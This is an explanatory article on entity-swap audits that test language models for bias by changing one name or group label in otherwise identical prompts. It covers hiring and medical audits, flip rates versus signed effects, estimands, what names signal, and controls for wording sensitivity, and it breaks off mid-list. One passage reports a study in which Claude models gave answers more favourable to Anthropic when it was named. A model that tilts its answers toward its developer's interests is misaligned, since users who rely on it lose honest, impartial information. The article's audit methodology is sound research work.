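# Pitfalls of Entity-Swap Prompts in Auditing AI Models

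## How entity-swap audits work and what they are used for

An entity-swap audit tests whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, responds differently to different people, groups or countries. The auditor writes two prompts that are identical except for one name, group label or country. Changing that one item is the entity swap, and comparing the model's answers to the two prompts is a paired audit. Researchers use these audits mainly to look for bias.

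In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, "yes" for a phone interview or "no" for a rejection. Each prompt contained a real job posting and an invented candidate's school, degree, past employers, age, gender and name. The two prompts in a pair differed only in the name, with a distinctively White name (say, Emily Walsh) in the first and a distinctively Black name (say, Lakisha Washington) in the second.

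A single pair in which the model answers yes for Emily and no for Lakisha proves very little, so Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through every model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, which they describe as discrimination in favour of White applicants. None of the thirteen later models showed a significant gap in that direction. Nine showed a significant gap in favour of Black names, although two of those gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

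Changing a name changed the model's answers, and the auditor based a claim about discrimination on that difference. Whether the difference supports the claim depends on what the edit changed and how the auditor counted the answers.

### The experiment behind the method

The design comes from labour economics. In a correspondence audit, researchers send fictitious written applications to real employers and count the replies. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which set out to measure racial discrimination in American hiring. Survey data could not show whether employers discriminated, because employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out, and these could explain any gap between Black and White workers. Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors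 are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites, sorted them into higher and lower quality, and usually sent each employer two of each. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They chose names that were much more common in one group than the other in Massachusetts birth certificates, then checked them with a street survey in Chicago. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not hear them as African-American, even though they were distinctively African-American in the birth records.

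"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" describes an experiment in which employers were sent 4,870 résumés, half with White-sounding names and half with African-American-sounding names. Résumés with White names received call-backs 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. By the paper's estimate, a White name increased call-backs as much as eight additional years of experience did.

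Random assignment of names to résumés makes this a causal finding, because it balanced the rest of the résumé across the two groups. In each group, 72 percent of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years in one and 7.83 in the other. A preference for experienced applicants therefore cannot explain the gap, so the gap must come from the names. But race alone may not explain it, because randomisation cannot separate the various things that a name conveys. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly, their effects concern "the racial soundingness of names". They also examined whether the names might have signalled social class, and found little evidence of this.

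In their less often quoted results by advertisement, about 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Another 8.4 percent favoured White applicants and 3.5 percent favoured African-American ones, so the average gap is the net effect of unequal treatment in both directions. These data also do not show why a particular employer called one applicant and not another, since no employer saw the same résumé under both names.

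The basic finding has held up in later work. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a 2022 study in which researchers sent employers over 83,000 applications. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names less often, by 2.1 percentage points.

### Measuring a difference

Statisticians describe such experiments in terms of potential outcomes: what would happen to the same case with and without the treatment. For a language model the equivalent is a pair of potential outputs. Write Y(a) for the answer the model would give to a prompt containing entity *a*, and Y(b) for its answer to the same prompt with entity *b* in its place. With "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0, the paired difference is

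D = Y(a) − Y(b),

which equals +1 when only *a* gets a yes, −1 when only *b* does, and 0 when the answers agree.

Auditors commonly summarise the differences across many pairs in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changed. The signed effect is the average of D, which keeps the direction of each change, so changes for and against a group can cancel. Five invented pairs show how much the two measures can differ.

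| Résumé | Answer for Emily | Answer for Lakisha | Paired difference | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | +1 | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | +1 | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 0 | No |
| **All five** | 3 of 5 yes | 3 of 5 yes | **Signed effect: 0** | **Flip rate: 80%** |

Reporting only the flip rate would make this model seem highly prejudiced, while reporting only the signed effect would make it seem indifferent to names. The table does not show which is closer to the truth. The model may prefer Emily for some jobs and Lakisha for others, or its choices may be close to random.

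The same thing happens in real data. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, a flip rate of 11.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-oss-120b's flips split almost evenly, 1,382 one way and 1,421 the other, for a gap of −0.16 points that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet judged by flip rate alone, it would look twice as biased as GPT-3.5-turbo. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits in medicine, states that "a flip rate is not a disparity estimate."

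To test direction, that study recommends McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used. The test ignores the pairs that agree and asks whether the rest split unevenly. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* pairs favour the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. GPT-3.5-turbo scores about 186 and GPT-oss-120b about 0.5.

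Recording only yes or no also loses information. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.95 for Emily and 0.80 for Lakisha. Yes is the more likely answer for both, so an audit that records only the more likely answer finds no flip. The difference does show up in the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to its alternative's. Here they are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for Emily and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for Lakisha.

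However, log-odds stretch the scale near probabilities of 0 and 1. Moving from a probability of 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70, though both moves alter one decision in a hundred. A large effect in log-odds may therefore matter little to applicants, so an auditor who reports one should also give the probabilities.

### How a language model differs from an employer

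A language model can assess the same résumé under Lakisha's name and then afresh under Emily's, as often as the auditor likes, whereas an employer who has already rejected it under one name will remember it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulated survey respondents with a GPT model, says that one of the biggest advantages of such experiments is that the researcher can always observe the same simulated subject both with and without the treatment.

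The same prompt can produce different answers, which complicates an audit. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and typically draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe a single output as one path through many alternatives. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that auditors need to do more than compare two outputs, because the two might differ by chance alone.

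A model that ignores names entirely can still have a high flip rate by chance. If it says yes with probability *p* whatever the name, two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42 percent at p = 0.7. It therefore makes more sense to treat each potential output as a random variable, as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) does for a fixed model, prompt template and sampling configuration, and to compare the probability of a yes under the two names. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, reduces the variation but does not reliably remove it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn that "Temperature 0 is not determinism," having found that two of the services they used added randomness outside their control.

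The auditor also controls the whole input. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not know what else an employer was considering, so they needed randomisation to balance those differences. In a paired audit, the prompts are identical except for the edit. If the answers still differ reliably over many reruns, the edit caused the difference. The auditor can establish this for a single résumé, which no correspondence audit of employers could do. Models that run on a company's servers still require some care because the company can update them without notice. For this reason, Young and Matthews (2026) recorded the time of every request in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*.

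### Where researchers use it

Hiring remains the most common subject, and recent hiring audits test more than the interview decision. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale for matched versions of 2,484 résumés. In medicine, Young and Matthews gave models the same pain cases with eight combinations of race and sex, and recorded the pain rating and whether the model recommended an opioid. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted country names into sentences on topics such as diplomatic credibility and found higher scores for Western industrialised nations than for the Global South. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares a model's tone and helpfulness across matched prompts about politicians from opposing sides, such as Obama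 and Reagan. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mention a possible investment in Anthropic, OpenAI or another AI firm.

### Three claims an audit may make

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) says that a name-based audit needs "both causal discipline and claim discipline". This means an auditor needs separate evidence for each of three claims: that the output changed, that the entity's meaning caused the change, and that the change is unfair.

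The claim that a swap changed the output is statistical, and it needs to be judged against how often the model's output changes between runs of the same prompt. One of the models that Young and Matthews tested, ministral-3, switched its decision about strong opioids in 18.9 percent of comparisons between a White man and a patient whose name signalled another identity, but it also switched in 16.0 percent of comparisons between two runs of an identical prompt. In their larger study of 24 model configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

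The claim also covers only the output the auditor measured. Keita and colleagues found that average salary estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male version of a résumé in every combination of model and recruiter role, but that the job recommendations showed only a small tilt towards managerial jobs. An audit of the recommendations alone would have made the models look less biased.

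Rerunning the prompts shows that the edit had an effect, but not that race, gender or nationality caused it. As *Compared to What?* (2026) explains in terms of causal inference, an auditor can word the same change of gender or race in many ways, and "the effect of gender" has no single value to estimate unless all of them produce the same outcome. A name may suggest class or age as well as race, and even a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may shift the answer somewhat. In Keita and colleagues' résumés, the honorific, pronouns and descriptive adjectives changed along with the name, so the salary gap is the effect of all those changes combined.

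To show that a change in a model's answer is unfair, an audit needs a premise about what the right answer is; statistics alone cannot show this. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) builds the premise into its choice of questions. In one, a user who works more than 40 hours a week in New Hampshire without overtime pay asks whether the employer is breaking the law. The user's race has no bearing on the correct answer, so a difference in answers by race counts as bias.

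The premise is harder to guarantee for countries and companies. Elbouanani and colleagues tried to write sentences that determine the answer regardless of the entity. For example, a government whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification" is not credible, whether it is Sweden's or Algeria's. They concede that some of the differences they measured may still reflect something like knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

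Finding no difference does not prove that a model is fair either, as *Belief-Sim* (2026) cautions about low flip rates. For example, a model that rejected every applicant would have a flip rate of zero.

Betley and colleagues show how a second prompt design can rule out a legitimate reason for a model's answers to change with the company named. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic. The models may have taken the question to be partly about Anthropic's prospects, which would make the name relevant. So the researchers also used a prompt in which the company appeared only as a tag at the end of a tweet, and the user asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher probabilities when the tag was Anthropic's.

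## What a swapped name or group label actually changes

Gao and colleagues changed two words in a candidate's profile, replacing Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington, and reported a finding about race. For the edit to support that finding, the model has to associate the names with groups, and that association has to be what changed its answer. An auditor can study each step, but each has its own estimand, the causal quantity that an audit sets out to estimate.

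### Four estimands

| Estimand | Question about the hiring model | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a string | Does the answer change when "Lakisha Washington" replaces "Emily Walsh"? | Repeated runs of the two prompts |
| Effect of a cue | Does the answer change, on average, when names of this kind signal a Black applicant instead of a White one? | Many names for each group and a rule for choosing them |
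| Effect of the inferred group | Does the answer change because the model takes the applicant to be Black? | A way to separate the model's inference from the words that prompted it |
| Effect of group membership | Would the model treat the same person differently if that person were Black instead of White? | An account of what else about the person would then be different |

The string effect is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because a result for Lakisha Washington does not carry over to Tanisha Banks. To say something about Black names in general, an auditor has to average over many of them. If B is a list of names that signal a Black applicant and W a list that signals a White one, the cue effect is

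(mean of Y(s) over names *s* in B) − (mean of Y(s) over names *s* in W),

where Y(s) is the model's answer to the prompt containing *s*. The result belongs to those two lists. Other names, or another kind of cue such as a dialect or an explicit label, define a different quantity, which may have a different value.

A difference in output caused by swapping names does not show that the model inferred anything about race. The model might respond to the name Lakisha without classifying the applicant as Black, perhaps because the name is rare in its training data. Or it might not connect the name with race, in which case finding no gap is no evidence of how it treats applicants it does take to be Black.

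Most people use "racial bias" to mean the effect of group membership, which is the effect furthest from what a swap measures. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) calculated from birth records that only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York state between 1994 and 2012 had a distinctively Black first name. Even a flawless name audit therefore describes how a model treats a minority of Black applicants. Some people's names give no usable signal. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of research that links names to demographic traits, mentions that three of its authors are trans and have names that popular inference methods probably cannot interpret.

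### Compound treatments

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before anyone audited a language model. Two people may each lose ten kilos, one by running and the other through illness, and end up in very different health, so the effect of losing ten kilos has no single value until someone specifies how the weight was lost.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the name treatment variation irrelevance to the assumption that such differences do not matter. For an audit, write Y(g, k) for the model's answer when wording *k* signals group *g*. The assumption is that

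Y(g, k) = Y(g, k′) for any two wordings *k* and *k′*,

at least on average over reruns. If it holds, the auditor can drop *k* and speak of the effect of the group. If it fails, the edit is what VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán call a compound treatment, one that changes several things at once, so that no one of them can take the credit for the effect.

*Compared to What?* argues that every demographic edit to a prompt is compound, because an attribute has to be expressed in words that have their own properties. Replacing "male" with "female" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but also the vocabulary, the grammatical links between words and the token statistics. The paper draws three options from the causal-inference literature. An auditor can specify the edit so narrowly that only one version remains, which means measuring the string effect again, try many versions and show that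 the result is stable, or report an average over a stated set of versions, as with the cue effect.

Social scientists have a related condition called information equivalence. A swap meets this condition if it changes only the reader's beliefs about the intended attribute. Even a one-word edit can fail, because the reader may draw several conclusions from that word.

### What else a name signals

Names can signal more than race to human readers, most clearly social class. Gaddis looked for names that had similar shares of Black mothers in the birth records but differed in the mothers' education. About 92 percent of boys named DaQuan and about 92 percent of boys named Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris' mothers.

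Gaddis then asked 7,881 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent of the time for the quarter with the most educated. An auditor who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names associated with less education, but matching the two groups on class will weaken the racial signal.

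Readers also infer social class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements about 1,000 names from 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. They placed people with Hispanic names lower still. The gap between Black and White names remained when respondents were told the person's education. It was considerably smaller for people with an Ivy League degree, but still statistically significant. Listing the same degree on both résumés, as hiring audits do, may therefore leave a difference in perceived class.

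These surveys asked people to think about class, which a busy employer might never do. Landgrave and Weller (2022), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined a survey with a correspondence audit to find out whether such impressions affect behaviour. In October 2018 they emailed 4,460 American state legislators under twelve names, asking for help registering to vote. Separate survey respondents rated the names, and 45 percent placed Jamal Gaines in the working class, compared with 22 percent for Kobe Jefferson and 12 percent for Ethan Miller.

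The legislators' reply rate fell by about 2.9 percentage points for every additional ten percentage points of raters who saw a name as working-class. The relationship held within racial groups as well as across them. When Landgrave and Weller put perceived race, class, gender and migrant status into one regression, the estimate for names perceived as Black was close to zero, while names perceived as Hispanic or working-class still received fewer replies. But twelve names are very few for separating these effects, and any other trait that happened to vary with perceived class could produce the same pattern.

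The same survey shows that a name can suggest that someone is an immigrant. Only 52 percent of raters took Michael Gonzalez for a natural-born citizen, compared with 91 percent for DeMar Washington. Landgrave and Weller had paired Hispanic surnames with English first names because they worried that Spanish first names would suggest that the person could not legally vote. The ratings supported this concern. With the same surnames, raters were 19 percentage points more likely to think someone was not a citizen if his first name was Jose rather than Joe. A person who believes this has a reason to answer an email about voter registration differently, even if they don't dislike Hispanic people.

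Other studies, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, have found less cause for concern. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (Butler and Homola, 2017) found no evidence that legislators responded to what names could signal about socioeconomic status or political resources. However, it measured those signals from public records. Crabtree and colleagues point out that people often misperceive economic reality, so records of who has a name may be a poor guide to what a reader assumes.

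Names also suggest age, although none of these three surveys asked about it. Tonneau and colleagues' audit of language models used Black women's names from several lists. One list has Bessie, Hattie and Mable, while another has Jamyah and Taniyah. The second list also includes Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa, as Black names, and Yitzchok, Patryk and Niamh as White names. Swapping a Black name for a White one from that list can change a person's apparent religion or country of origin along with their race.

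### Four cues for the same group

Human raters can only suggest what a model might take from a name. Tonneau and colleagues tested models directly, and compared names with other ways of signalling race and gender. They began with 501 questions that a user might ask about symptoms, a starting salary or a legal problem, and expanded these into 14,440 prompts. To each they added cues for Black or White, male or female Americans:

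- **Names:** a line of stored "memory" at the start of the prompt gave the user's first name, from one of three published lists.
- **Explicit labels:** a memory line stated the user's race or gender.
- **Dialog history:** the question followed an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group.
- **Dialect:** a model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect associated with Black Americans. This cue was for race only.

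This produced 14.8 million prompts for three models: Llama-3.1 8B from Meta, OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI.

Different cues that a user is Black do not always shift the model's answers in the same way. For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts across prompts. The shifts from different lists of Black names correlated at about 0.99, and those from the two sources of conversations at about 0.92. Correlations between different kinds of cue were lower: 0.84 between names and explicit labels, about 0.7 between conversations and the other cues, and only 0.49 between AAVE and the other cues.

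The 0.99 correlation between name lists may mostly reflect the effect of having any name in the prompt, since the shifts caused by Black names and by White names also correlated at about 0.99. Across all the cues, Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98, but different cues for the same group correlated at only 0.66, so the kind of cue mattered more to the answers than the group it signalled.

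Because of this instability, an auditor could report a bias in either direction from the same questions, depending on the cue. For each of nine combinations of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. They counted a reversal when one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. They found reversals in eight of the nine combinations for race, and also in eight for gender. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue.

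Some of the reversals are tiny. GPT-5.2's salary ratios ranged only from 0.999 to 1.018, and a study of this size can detect differences that would hardly matter to a user.

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated that an auditor using a single cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. They overstate this result by describing it as getting the direction of the difference wrong, because their count includes cases where only the single cue or only the majority showed a difference. The majority conclusion could itself be wrong, since three of the seven or eight cues in each vote were lists of names, which tend to give similar results.

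Tonneau and colleagues then asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialog history (two sources) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

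A name that the auditor counted as Black usually did not lead the model to say that the user was Black. The models' guesses also tracked their advice more closely than the cues did. After controlling for the cue, the readability of the text and the question, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White. The Black cue itself added $238. The guess was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations of task and model, and in all seven it had a larger coefficient than the cue.

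These coefficients can't be read as the effect of the inferred group, because nobody randomised the guesses and a model may name a race when asked without having used it when giving advice. The problem is worse for OLMo2-7B, which almost never guessed "Black" without an explicit label, so its coefficient for inferred race is hard to separate from the effect of the label.

The OLMo2-7B results also show that a cue can change answers without any measurable inference about race. The model never identified a user writing in AAVE as Black, yet something about the wording was enough to make its answers differ from those to the original prompts by as much as 8 percent. Cues vary widely in how much they change the text. The average prompt has 42 words without a cue and 182 or 288 with an earlier conversation before it. The conversations raised the reading level by about five school grades, while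 AAVE lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

The dialect results need particular caution because their White reference is the original question in standard English, with no racial cue, whereas the other comparisons set a Black cue against a White one. This matters less for Llama-3.1 and OLMo2-7B, which guessed "White" for nearly every prompt without a cue. GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown" to those prompts, so its dialect ratio compares a Black cue with no racial signal. Using a White regional dialect as the reference would not have solved the problem, because it would have introduced differences in region and class.

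The study also covers only American users and answers limited to yes, no or a number. Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 only once on each prompt, but when they repeated a sample of those prompts, the variation between runs was 5 to 18 times smaller than between cues.

### A swap that changes two people

In a story about two people, an edit meant for one can also change the other. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a test of whether models judge men and women by the same standard. It has 1,298 scenarios in which users describe something they did wrong and ask whether it was reasonable. In one, a beekeeper has spent money meant for the bees' winter sugar without asking the partner who runs the apiary with them.

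Ten models were harsher on men than on women. In the scenarios about couples, they put the full blame on the user 23 percentage points more often, on average, when the user was a man. GPT-5.4 fully blamed male users in 90.2 percent of cases and female users in 67.9 percent. One of the ten, Gemini-3-Pro, also scored all the answers, and human annotators who did not know the user's gender mostly agreed with its comparisons.

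However, the male version of the beekeeper's prompt begins "I am a man" and refers to "my girlfriend", while the female version begins "I am a woman" and refers to "my boyfriend". The man has wronged a woman, and the woman has wronged a man. Write Y(user, partner) for the model's level of blame. The gap that Si and colleagues measured is then the sum of two effects:

Y(man, woman) − Y(woman, man) = [Y(man, woman) − Y(woman, woman)] + [Y(woman, woman) − Y(woman, man)].

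Only the user's gender changes in the first bracket, and only the partner's changes in the second. The model may be lenient towards women who do wrong, or strict with anyone who wrongs a woman, and an auditor cannot tell which from the total.

GAMA-Bench also has scenarios about public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, in which only the user's gender changes. The gap in full blame falls to about 6 points there, so some gap remains even when nothing but the user's gender changes. The partner's gender may not account for all of the other 17 points, because the public scenarios also describe different behaviour, between people who are not in a relationship. Si and colleagues suggest that such conflicts give a model less opportunity to talk about insecurity or poor communication.

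*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects using 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The study made four versions of each post, one for each combination of the poster's and the other person's genders, and asked four models for a verdict.

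Making the poster a woman reduced the odds of a guilty verdict by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. For GPT-5 mini, the two effects are −0.43 and +2.22 in log-odds, so changing from a woman who wrongs a man to a man who wrongs a woman adds 2.65. The other person's gender accounts for 84 percent of that total, and across the four models its share ranges from 74 to 92 percent. Although these effects on the odds are large, a gender change altered only 5 to 19 percent of verdicts.

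Sharma and colleagues used other models and asked for verdicts, while GAMA-Bench scores the wording of advice, so we cannot use these percentages to divide the 23-point gap. They do show that an auditor should not attribute the whole gap to the wrongdoer's gender. The study may slightly understate the effect of the poster's gender, because in a check of 50 rewritten posts, the text conveyed the intended gender in every case for the other person but in only 92 percent for the poster.

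In the four-version design, changing one partner's gender turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, and the model might react to that change. Such a reaction should appear in the regression as an interaction between the two genders, but the interaction was small and never significant. Sharma and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about people who were not romantically involved. The effect of the other person's gender shrank from a range of 1.00 to 2.22 in log-odds to a range of 0.72 to 1.44, but remained significant in all four models. The effect of the poster's gender remained significant in three.

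### Can anyone change race or sex alone?

For a couple, no edit can change one partner's gender and leave everything else as it was. Either the other partner's gender changes too, or the couple goes from different-sex to same-sex. Some scholars think that race and sex are always like this. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made the case about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). With the philosopher Lily Hu, she applied a similar argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). In outline:

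1. For sex to have an effect on a decision with all else equal, it must be possible to change sex by itself. Causal models assume this under the name of modularity: an intervention on one part of the model leaves the other parts working as before.
2. Sex and race, in the sense that matters for discrimination, are social positions. The work, schooling and treatment that a society attaches to women or to Black people help to make those positions what they are.
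3. Something that makes up a category is not an effect of it. In football, the ball crossing the line does not cause a goal; it counts as one. An auditor therefore cannot hold these features fixed, switch the category and still be talking about the same category.
4. "The effect of race, all else equal" therefore does not describe a real quantity, and no audit can measure it.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that every feature associated with race is part of what race is. Someone could agree that race is a social position and still doubt this. Typing speed, for example, might differ on average between racial groups without having anything to do with what race means. The argument needs a way to tell such features from the ones that are part of race, and people will disagree about where a university degree or a postcode belongs.

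The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow defended causal research on race in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016). They were responding to an older objection that race cannot be a cause in the experimental sense because no experimenter can assign it, a principle statisticians put as "no causation without manipulation". Sen and Wasow accept that this would be a problem if race were a single, unchangeable trait, but they argue that it is a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class, and that researchers can vary some of these. Without changing anyone's race, researchers can expose an employer to a racial cue and measure the employer's reaction, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

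Both sides reject the idea that race is one fixed trait, but they disagree about whether a researcher can still learn about race from one element after separating it from the rest. Suppose that a model rejects Lakisha only because it infers that she is poor. Following Sen and Wasow, an auditor could combine each name with explicit information about class and see how much of the gap remains. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the remaining gap is not the true effect of race, because if an association with poverty is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, a model that acts on that association may be discriminating by race.

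Crabtree and colleagues describe the same choice in practical terms. Researchers who see the class signal as a "feature, not a bug" regard it as one of the ways racial discrimination works, so they should not adjust for it. Those who see it as a bug will look for names that match on class. But matching names this way assumes that perceptions of race do not themselves cause perceptions of class, which is doubtful given how respondents in Crabtree and colleagues' study judged the names. They think the right choice depends on the context, and that researchers should say which effect they want to estimate.

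On either view, Gao and colleagues can report that GPT-3.5-turbo chose candidates with their White names 2.12 percentage points more often than the same candidates with their Black names, because an auditor really can change text one piece at a time. Under Sen and Wasow's approach, they can also call this the effect of exposure to a racial cue and try to divide it among the elements of the bundle with further experiments. Under Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's approach, they can call it racial discrimination without dividing it up, provided that they explain what the names convey about race in hiring and why acting on that is wrong. Neither approach supports the claim that a Black applicant's chances would rise by 2.12 points if the applicant were White and otherwise the same.

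## Telling an entity effect from general sensitivity to wording

Swapping a name changes the wording of a prompt as well as the person in it, and a language model may answer differently after any change of wording. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island full of treasure but loses everyone she loves. They renamed the captain Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. The second story matches the first until the island comes into view, but Maeve gets back a lost love and the story ends happily. The text also changed when they deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship.

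A model computes the probability of each next token from all the tokens before it, so an edit anywhere in the prompt can shift those probabilities. A small shift often doesn't change the next token, but once one token changes, the model generates the rest of its response from different text.

An auditor who gets different answers for Emily and Lakisha has to rule out random variation between runs and the model's general sensitivity to wording before attributing the difference to what the names mean.

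### Sampling noise

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured both kinds of variation on the same material. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, phrasing each question in five equivalent ways and setting the temperature to zero. In 17.1 percent of the 1,600 model-statement pairs, the answer changed at least once across the five wordings.

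Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. On a subset of 320 combinations, Gan and colleagues compared three wordings of a prompt with three runs of one identical prompt. The answer changed in 10.5 percent of cases across the wordings and in 6.3 percent across the identical runs. Rewording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 7.5.

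Auditors can average sampling noise away with enough reruns, or they can remove much of it by coupling the runs. A common way to draw a token is to give every candidate token *t*, with probability p(t), a random number U(t) from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel, and to choose the token with the largest value of

log p(t) + U(t).

In coupled sampling, the auditor uses the same random numbers for both prompts instead of drawing new ones for each run. Chatzi and colleagues generated Maeve's story this way, so different random numbers cannot explain its new ending.

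Suppose a hiring model gives Emily a yes with probability 0.75 and Lakisha a yes with probability 0.70. In independent runs, only Emily gets a yes 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5 percent of the time, and only Lakisha gets one 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5 percent of the time. The answers therefore differ in 40 percent of pairs, although the gap is 5 points. Coupled runs use the same random numbers for both names, and any numbers that produce a yes for Lakisha also produce one for Emily. The answers then differ in 5 percent of pairs, always in Emily's favour. Coupling leaves the expected gap unchanged but reduces the variance of the estimate to about an eighth, so the auditor needs about an eighth as many runs for the same precision.

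These formulas come from *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), who compared different models on the same prompt instead of different prompts on the same model. Coupling reduced the number of samples they needed by up to 75 percent when the models were similar. They point out that an auditor can read the probabilities directly when answers are limited to two words, so coupling is more useful for longer answers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a related method for text that a model has already written. The method infers random numbers that could have produced the text and reuses them after an intervention.

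Coupling doesn't control for sensitivity to wording. If a paraphrase of Lakisha's résumé also raised the probability of a yes from 0.70 to 0.75, coupled runs of the original and the paraphrase would differ in 5 percent of pairs too, all in the same direction. The auditor could be sure that swapping the name affected the answers, but not whether the model was responding to the name itself or just to a change in wording.

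### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Zihao Yang, Mosh Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Byron Wallace propose a control for this in *Compared to What?*. Since every demographic edit is a compound treatment, they compare it with an edit that changes only the wording. Their main method has five steps:

1. **Make the targeted edit.** For each prompt *p*, write a version *p′* with the patient's gender swapped, for example.
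2. **Write a matching paraphrase.** Calculate what share of the tokens the swap changed, then have another model (GPT-5.2) reword the original prompt to the same extent without changing its meaning. Call the result *p″*.
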